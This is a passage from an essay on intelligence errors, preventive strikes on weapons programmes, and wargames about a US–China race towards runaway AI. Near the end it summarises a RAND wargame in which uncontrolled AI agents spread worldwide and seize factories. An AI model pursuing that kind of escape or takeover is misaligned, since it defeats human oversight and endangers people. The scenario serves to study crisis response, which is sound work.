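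Western governments did much worse at assessing the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

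According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012), Soviet officials assumed that the United States was cheating too. American officials had given up their own biological weapons in 1969, partly because they saw little military use for them, so they found it harder to imagine a rival investing so heavily. The work was easy to disguise, since a fermenter that grows anthrax looks much like one that grows vaccine. AI research is even easier to disguise, because a data centre can be used to train a dangerous model one week and to answer customers' questions the next, without any change to the building.

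### Iraq, twice

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence generally thought Iraq was several years from a nuclear weapon. When the bombing began, the target list included two nuclear sites. After the war, inspectors found more than twenty, and some inspectors thought the programme had been only a year or two from a bomb. Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as wasteful. Few Western analysts had looked for it, because no modern American engineer would have chosen it. In 1995, Iraq also admitted to having made biological weapons, which inspectors had not found.

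Those surprises shaped the next estimate, in October 2002, when the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. State Department analysts dissented on the nuclear part. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about these weapons.

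According to the commission's 2005 report, the CIA thought that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, but they were for ordinary rockets. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented mobile biological laboratories, and American military intelligence circulated almost a hundred reports based on his claims without checking him properly. Analysts also saw more lorries at suspected chemical sites in 2002 and concluded that activity was growing, but part of the increase probably came from satellites photographing those sites more often.

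The same thing could easily happen with AI. A government that became worried about a Chinese developer would watch it more closely and collect more signs of activity, and the government might mistake the extra signs for an acceleration.

Saddam Hussein contributed to the mistake by behaving as if he had something to hide. He had destroyed weapons secretly and without good records, and he wanted Iran to think he might still have some. American analysts assumed that a ruler with nothing to hide would have proved it to survive. The commission found no sign that officials had ordered analysts to change their conclusions, though it said they had worked in a climate that did not encourage doubt. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who reviewed the case for the CIA, argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the agencies' conclusion was plausible given their evidence, and that their main fault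 was being far too certain. A better estimate might therefore have presented the same conclusion as only probable, and a president who already wanted a war could still have used it.

### What an empty search is worth

Finding nothing is informative only if a search would probably have found something that was there. Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a rival has a secret project. Finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 4% if their spies would detect such a project 90% of the time, but only to about 20% if they would detect it 40% of the time. Before 1991, the agencies gave too much weight to the results of a weak search.

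In 2002 American officials made the opposite error. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that November and found no stockpiles, but the officials took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them. No amount of searching can reassure a government that reasons this way. A president convinced that China had a secret AI project could dismiss a dozen clean inspection reports on the same grounds.

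These are all errors in estimating *q*, the chance that the rival is close, in the earlier rule for when an attack is worthwhile. When a government suddenly discovers that it has underestimated a rival, it has less time to decide and less faith in its own analysts, and it may overcorrect.

### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

Nuclear programmes need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and leave traces. The nearest equivalents for AI are chips and electricity, which reveal much less.

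| Indicator | What an outsider could learn | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rough totals from sales and factory output | Smuggled chips, and what the known ones are doing |
| Electricity | Approximate use at large sites | Whether a site is training models, running experiments or serving users |
| Buildings | Construction, often many months before opening | How much computing power the developer rents elsewhere |
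| Staff | Who moves where, and who stops publishing | What they are working on |
| Published models | Abilities, which anyone can test | Whether a better model exists inside the company |
| Algorithms | Whatever the developer publishes or spies obtain | Most recent discoveries |
| Internal models | Leaks and occasional company statements | Their number, abilities and uses |
| Share of research done by AI | Company claims and a few outside reviews | Nearly everything, without access to staff and records |

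Scientists have used published material before to judge whether a secret programme existed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, correctly guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. In Britain, Rudolf Peierls looked through German university lecture lists and found most physicists teaching their usual subjects in their usual places, which suggested that Germany had no project on the American scale. Neither approach would work as well on AI companies, because they already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons, and a researcher who stops publishing has probably moved to a better-paid job.

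The two governments also differ in how much they can see of each other's work. Arnold points out in an AI Frontiers essay that many leading Chinese developers release their models openly, which lets American analysts study them directly. But Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones, where security has been lax. If so, American officials would know a good deal about the models Chinese companies have finished but little about those they are building now, while Chinese officials might know about both kinds of American model. That would make a false alarm more likely in Washington, even though Beijing has more cause for alarm because it is behind.

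### How far behind is China?

Estimates of China's lag have varied widely even when based on published models, which should be the easiest indicator to agree on. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the American leaders. The following April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of about two months.

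Both figures came from real tests, and they differ because of which tests were chosen. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, and public tests stop distinguishing between models once all of them score near the top. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because it chose its tests before seeing the results, though CAISI is part of one of the two competing governments.

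In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. The Chinese model, released in June, was about six months behind overall, roughly matching an American model from December, and about four months behind at hacking, where it roughly matched one from February. Its developer had ranked it between two newer American models.

The widest disagreement came a week later. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead gone, largely on the strength of rankings for coding and text. By 23 July British and American government testers had published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41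 tasks that involved writing attacks on browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. These tests covered only hacking, so Kimi K3 may well have been closer in other fields. But a president who read only the Axios headline would have had a very different picture from one who waited six days for the test results.

Other sources give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the performance gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3%. But on 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models. A 3% gap and a nine-month gap can both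 be true, since gaining a few points on a nearly saturated test may take many months.

Longer data series give steadier estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two recent Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for the leading open-weight models through most of 2025. The lag seems to be roughly half a year and to have shrunk somewhat. However, all these figures compare released models, so they don't measure the gap between the unreleased models with which an intelligence explosion would begin.

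Smuggled chips make the lag harder to interpret. Axios reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive smuggling networks, and a count based on legal sales misses these chips. If a developer secretly has 50% more chips than analysts think, the analysts will overrate the efficiency of its methods by 50% and may mistake extra hardware for an algorithmic breakthrough. But the efficiency could also be real. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a single year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI notes that companies with so little computing power can partly compensate by using it well.

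A third explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate the abilities China developed itself from those it gets from the United States through means such as smuggled chips and distillation. They want to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. The distinction also matters to a government that fears a rival's runaway self-improvement. A developer that depends on distillation may stay close behind the leader but be unable to pull ahead alone, whereas one with better algorithms might pull ahead.

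Good information also has to reach someone who will use it. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also introduce errors into intelligence. CNN disclosed such a case on 18 September 2026 in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). That spring, during the American war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

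According to CNN's sources, as summarised by Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship*, the mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying evidence and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

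The account rests on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the special operations headquarters for the Pacific answered CNN's questions. One of the sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, agrees, and complains that the technology industry worries about imaginary disasters and ignores this one. The claim is possible but probably too strong. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients, and China responded by angrily demanding an apology. An armed boarding in wartime would have been more dangerous, especially if the crew had resisted.

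As with Curveball, a doubtful claim was put into a familiar format and reached readers who could not see how weak it was. Checking the source worked in 2026 and would have worked in 2002. CNN found that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying their output, so the check may have depended on a few careful officials. The claim was also easier to check because it was about specific cargo, and a boarding party could eventually have opened the containers. If an analyst's chatbot wrongly concluded that AI was doing most of a Chinese company's research, officials could reread the same intercepts but would have nothing physical to inspect.

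## History: attacks on weapons programmes, considered and carried out

A mistaken estimate of a rival's programme does the most harm if it leads to an attack. Since 1945, several governments have believed that an enemy was close to a decisive weapon, nearly always a nuclear one, and have considered destroying the programme before it succeeded. In the best-documented cases, they often decided against it. Historians know most about the American debates because the United States has opened many of its archives, so other countries may have come close to attacking without historians knowing.

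### Attacks that governments decided against

After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American officials knew that their nuclear lead would shrink. In 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful. NSC-68, a policy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in April 1950, predicted that the Soviets would have about 200 by 1954, enough to seriously damage the United States. In the summer of 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel peace, and the head of the Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, boasted that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Truman's administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson.

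NSC-68 rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. It also judged that such a war was unlikely to work, since bombing alone would probably not force a surrender and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Eisenhower raised the question again in 1953, and his government formally ruled out preventive war at the end of 1954. Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that the idea had much wider support among officials than their public statements suggested. Even so, the United States did not attack, although it had a huge lead and a rough estimate of when that lead would end.

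John F. Kennedy was more alarmed by China's bomb than most of his advisers were. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) describes the American planning, which included options for air strikes and raids by commandos from Taiwan. But a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, concluded in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much, that China would use it cautiously, and that an attack would delay the programme by a few years at best.

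On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities. China tested its bomb a month later. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant they thought was not yet working. A raid on the suspected plutonium reactor might therefore not have prevented the test. Rachel Whitlark argues in *All Options on the Table* (2021) that leaders' beliefs about nuclear weapons largely determine whether they consider preventive war, and uses the difference between Kennedy and Johnson as evidence. If she is right, an AI crisis would be harder to predict, because few leaders have said in detail what they think superintelligence would do.

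The Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border that March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites. American officials made clear they would not welcome an attack. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing that October. They had also agreed to border talks, and the Soviet Union never attacked.

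It is unclear how close the Soviet leaders came to ordering an attack. The soundings may have been meant mainly to frighten China into negotiating, and if so they worked. They did not slow the nuclear programme, and China tested a hydrogen bomb that September. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction could cite the talks as some evidence for their view, though talking about a border required China to give up much less than stopping its AI research would.

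In June 1994 the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb the reactor complex at Yongbyon, where North Korea was removing fuel that could yield plutonium for several bombs. Commanders had warned that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and returned with the outline of a deal. The resulting deal froze plutonium production for about eight years, although North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium during that time. The freeze lasted longer than the delay most analysts attribute to any of the attacks on Iran.

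### Attacks that governments carried out

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was probably still years from a bomb, but Israel expected the reactor to start within months, after which bombing it could have spread radioactive material over the city. The reactor's start was therefore the deadline for an attack. A government considering an attack on an AI project might face a similar deadline if it expected the developer to copy the model weights to other sites after training.

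The raid destroyed the reactor, but its effect on the programme is disputed. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer draws on Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without an organised programme. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started one in secret, with far more money and staff. It relied on enriched uranium and surprised inspectors in 1991. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq lost its plutonium route and still had no bomb ten years later. Both can be true, but Israel could not monitor the secret programme as it could the reactor.

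Israel's attack on Syria went better. Early in 2007, Israeli agents obtained photographs of a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help, from a Syrian official's computer. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to bomb it. American analysts were sure that it was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush preferred diplomacy, and Israel bombed the reactor itself that September. Israel said nothing publicly about the attack for more than a decade, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. The project had depended on foreign help and a single building, so the attack is a poor guide to what would happen if a state attacked an industry with dozens of sites.

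Stuxnet, a worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. American intelligence had judged in 2007 that Iran could probably produce enough uranium for a bomb sometime between 2010 and 2015. Sabotage appealed to Washington partly because it might persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. Officials told the journalist David Sanger that the worm had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) because Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had kept growing, and the delay may have been close to nothing.

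### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in nine days later. Israeli officials said Iran could have a weapon within months, but American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Estimates of how far the strikes set back the programme also differed. American military intelligence initially estimated a few months and the Pentagon later said up to two years, while President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme.

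On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. PTI's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) notes that Trump gave Iran's nuclear ambitions as a major reason for the war. So the first attack satisfied the attackers for about eight months. Yet Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair the damaged sites. A photograph in Murphy's *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) shows that Iran had put a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz by January. The roof might hide salvage work from satellites, or it might have no such purpose.

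By then the main worry was Iran's enriched uranium rather than its buildings. Before the first attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, and inspectors have not been able to verify what has happened to it since. The Associated Press article *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) says the IAEA reported in June 2026 that it had no information on the stockpile and could not carry out its duties. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports experts' warnings that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs if it were enriched further.

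The attackers then had to negotiate over what they had failed to destroy. A memorandum in June called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, as Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports. But the war continued into October, when Vice President JD Vance demanded a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity. In November Iran ruled out sending its uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026).

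An attack on an AI project could easily end the same way. Model weights are much easier to move and hide than uranium, and a government that had just lost its data centres would be unlikely to let inspectors search for copies. Chips are a better target because they are bulky and hard to replace. Destroying enough of them could slow a project even if every file survived.

### What researchers find across the cases

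*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, pairs countries that had nuclear programmes with possible attackers and examines, for each year from 1941 to 2000, whether the possible attacker struck the programme or seriously considered doing so. Both were more likely when the two countries had already fought each other, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests were far apart.

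The United States and China fought in Korea, China is autocratic, and their interests diverge widely. An American government alarmed by a Chinese AI project would therefore meet all three conditions, while a Chinese government alarmed by an American one would meet two. This is some evidence of motive but very little evidence of how likely an attack is, since attacks are rare and the data leave out plans that stayed secret. In a second article, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann found that some attacks had delayed a programme, but that the conditions behind those successes would be hard to repeat.

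Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) uses a formal model and one case history, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, to explain why a state would attack on weak evidence. In the model, one state chooses whether to build up its military power, and its rival must decide whether to attack without seeing that choice clearly. If the rival could see any build-up clearly, there would be no war, because the first state would know that a build-up would provoke an attack. If the first state can hide a build-up, it is tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon, and the rival may attack on suspicion.

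They also found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit a state that was not arming. The threat of an effective attack deters most states from arming, so a larger share of those that still look suspicious are innocent. Under the earlier rule for when an attack is worthwhile, greater effectiveness also makes mistakes more likely, because a government needs less certainty to attack. In the rule's first example, an attack that worked half the time needed a chance of more than 40% that the rival was close. If it worked 90% of the time, about 22% would be enough, and a government that attacked at that probability would be wrong nearly four times in five. Better means of sabotaging AI projects could therefore lead to more attacks on projects that were nowhere near an intelligence explosion.

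### From cyberattack to armed force

Governments have seldom answered cyberattacks with force. Iran is suspected of responding to Stuxnet with cyberattacks on American banks and on the oil company Saudi Aramco, where a virus wiped about 30,000 computers in 2012. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds that responses have mostly been restrained and limited to cyberspace, apart from some arrests and sanctions. The clearest exceptions came during fighting that had already begun, as in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers.

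Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found 110 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011, involving only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals. Most did little damage, which may be the main reason no state responded by bombing another. If so, the record is a poor guide to how a state would respond to an attack that wiped out months of its AI research.

For *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that had the same effects but used different means. People were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack. The respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, but the result suggests that the means of attack matters as well as the damage.

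Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied a more dangerous situation in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They ran a crisis game with 580 players and varied whether a team could hack its enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Teams that had a cyberweapon and trusted it too much attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. This was a greater danger than fear of being hacked, which did not push teams into using nuclear weapons first. However, teams that knew they were vulnerable were inclined to automate nuclear launches or let subordinates order them. A government that believed its AI had found a way into the other side's command system could likewise become overconfident and attack more aggressively.

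Cyberattacks may also become more destructive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that cyberweapons have nearly always been tactical in practice, despite decades of predictions that they would decide conflicts. Attackers could not confidently predict the effects, had to work around complicated secrecy rules, and never had enough experts. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to help mainly by easing the shortage of experts. A RAND study from June 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), supports this point. It found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking far more accessible to non-experts than the language models of 2025 had. In an earlier RAND study, people given AI tools had shown no statistically significant improvement.

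Even with more experts, states would still struggle to predict the effects of a cyberattack, a problem that matters most in a crisis. A worm meant to ruin one training run might spread to a hospital or a missile warning system. Lohn adds that if AI increases the number of attacks, one of them is more likely to provoke a military response instead of a cyber one. But he also points out that easier hacking makes retaliation by hacking more attractive, which could keep a conflict in cyberspace. Rendall and colleagues worry about attacks that nobody notices, since a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already compromised its systems.

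### Data centres in war

On 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute judged this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026) reports that banking and payment services failed across the region.

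Iran also published a list of 29 technology sites it planned to strike. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that by August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the region, including one in Iran that the Americans hit in response. Iran attacked Amazon's site in Bahrain again on 21 July. Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards called this a reply to an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction. CNN quotes another Iranian justification, that Amazon provides cloud services to American military intelligence.

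The damage has lasted. In September Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company's Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers who kept copies elsewhere could usually keep operating. Insurance has become expensive or unobtainable for some projects in the region, and the Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

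A few cheap drones put some data centres out of use for more than six months, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that they are easy to damage. An insurer told CNN that little can be done to harden what are in effect giant warehouses. The attacks also support Hendrycks's critics, because companies responded by relying on copies and governments began to consider building underground. But the two sides were already at war, and neither was trying to stop the other from developing AI. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of how China or the United States would react to a peacetime strike on a data centre, although they do show that commercial ownership would not protect the building.

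### Targets with nuclear weapons

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which Iraq, Syria and Iran did not have when other countries attacked their programmes. The closest precedents for an attack on either are therefore the attacks planned in the 1950s and the one the Soviet Union sounded out other governments about in 1969, none of which was carried out. China had far fewer warheads in 1969 than the roughly 600 it has now, and no missile that could reach the United States.

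Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. In May 2025 India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases, and in June Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. None of these attacks drew a nuclear response. But Ukraine was defending itself in the fourth year of a war, and India and Pakistan stopped after four days. Starting a war with a nuclear power by bombing its most valuable industry would be a much larger step.

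The Cuban missile crisis is the best reason to think a government might take such a step. The Soviet missiles would have increased the threat to American cities but would not have removed America's ability to retaliate, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, doubted that they changed the military balance much. Kennedy still risked a nuclear war to get rid of them. He later told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that he had put the odds of war between one in three and even. If the harm of a nuclear war is 300, as in the earlier example, a one-in-three chance brings the expected harm of acting to 105, which is more than the loss of 100 that an attack on an AI project was supposed to prevent. Leaders who felt their country's survival or their own standing was at stake might accept a risk that is too high under the rule.

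The risk was also larger than Kennedy knew. American intelligence thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were about 40,000, and did not know that the troops had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended air strikes followed by an invasion.

In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy accepted a high risk of war, but he chose a blockade over an air strike, which would have killed Soviet soldiers on the first day. He also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Cuba was close to the United States, which had overwhelming conventional forces in the area, and aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving. An American president facing a Chinese AI project would have none of these advantages, and an attack would mean bombing the Chinese mainland. The crisis makes it quite believable that such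 a president would threaten China or cut off its supply of chips at real risk of war, but it is much weaker evidence that the president would order the bombing.

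## Exercises with officials and former officials

A president who heard that a rival was close to runaway AI self-improvement would probably call a meeting of advisers, as Kennedy did when he met with about a dozen of them over nearly two weeks to work out his response to the missiles in Cuba. Since 2025, RAND has simulated many such meetings to learn what participants would ask for and where they would disagree. Members of Congress, the Biden White House and scholars at Stanford's Hoover Institution have taken part in other exercises, on Taiwan or the wider rivalry with China.

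### RAND's Day After AGI series

RAND calls its exercises "Day After AGI" games, after a format its researchers developed in the 1990s for crises over nuclear proliferation. Ten to 16 people typically sit as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that debates a crisis before the president decides. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions and then argue over what to recommend. In a second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and at the end the players look back at their first advice. Each scenario takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

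The exercise lasts two hours and players don't need to prepare, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is 13 or 14 players per run, each with less than nine minutes to speak on average, even before subtracting time for briefings. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

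Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND expects American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with them all in advance. Its analysts therefore record what players need to find out, which tools they wish the government had, and which plans they wish already existed. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) also calls for advance planning, including for a technological surprise that puts China ahead.

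Some of the money comes from donors who worry about AI catastrophes, such as Open Philanthropy and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots is the closest of RAND's published scenarios to a crisis over runaway AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI.

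Players had to decide how much of this to believe. China's decision to spend $200 billion was good evidence of what Beijing wanted, but poor evidence that it could succeed in a year. The American company was asking for help when it made its claim, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Players wanted the government to be able to judge such claims and to understand the most advanced AI work at home and abroad. They also wanted an established process for officials to deal with AI companies. Real requests from companies have since made this need more urgent.

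Players then debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. New power supplies would probably arrive too late to help meet a 12-month deadline. The government could share data much faster, but that would put secrets in the companies that foreign spies most want to infiltrate.

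The hardest disagreement was over what China would gain by developing AGI first. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage more seriously considered options that would help American AI but might make a crisis with China less stable. They favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Much depended on how long each player thought the United States had to act, which depended on what that player meant by AGI.

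An aggressive response could consist of measures to slow China's progress or speed up America's, rather than an attack. Even then, bypassing normal procedures is risky. Proposals usually pass through working groups and a committee of deputies before they reach the cabinet. Skipping those stages saves time but removes people who might notice that the intelligence is weak. During the war with Iran, American forces were about to board a Chinese ship when officials checked the evidence behind an AI-written report and stopped the operation.

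Players also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China.

The formal models depend on the same two judgements, about the prize and the danger. The split over first-mover advantage also fits Burdette and Demelash's account of when leaders would attack. This is encouraging for the theory, but the exercise can't show that belief in a first-mover advantage caused a player's recommendation. A player who already distrusted China may have found the idea of a lasting advantage easier to accept.

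### Stealing or disrupting a Chinese system

In March 2026, RAND reported on six runs of another scenario, Cyber Surprise, in which players had to respond to a Chinese AI system. The players favoured acquiring or disrupting it. This gives some support to Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction of sabotage. CNAS has since recommended preparing for much the same options.

It would be hard to steal the system and sabotage it at the same time. Theft requires the system to keep running and the break-in to stay hidden, but sabotage may alert the owner, who can then shut the intruder out. A government that wanted both a copy and a delay would have to steal first and leave the system in Chinese hands in the meantime. If Chinese engineers found the intruders before the sabotage began, they could not easily tell whether the Americans meant to copy the system or sabotage it.

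*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, in which states also race for a dangerous capability. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups then try to obtain similar weapons. Players argued over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. They also argued over which acts should count as crossing a line, and the thresholds for escalation and deterrence remained one of the main issues even with a pandemic under way. Officials would probably find it harder to agree on a threshold for AI research that had not yet hurt anyone.

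### Who did it?

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack by an unknown attacker. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that began in spring 2025. As the game opens, hackers or machines have taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. In Los Angeles, 26 people have died, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attack was carried out by AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread around the world and begun to seize factories.

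In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

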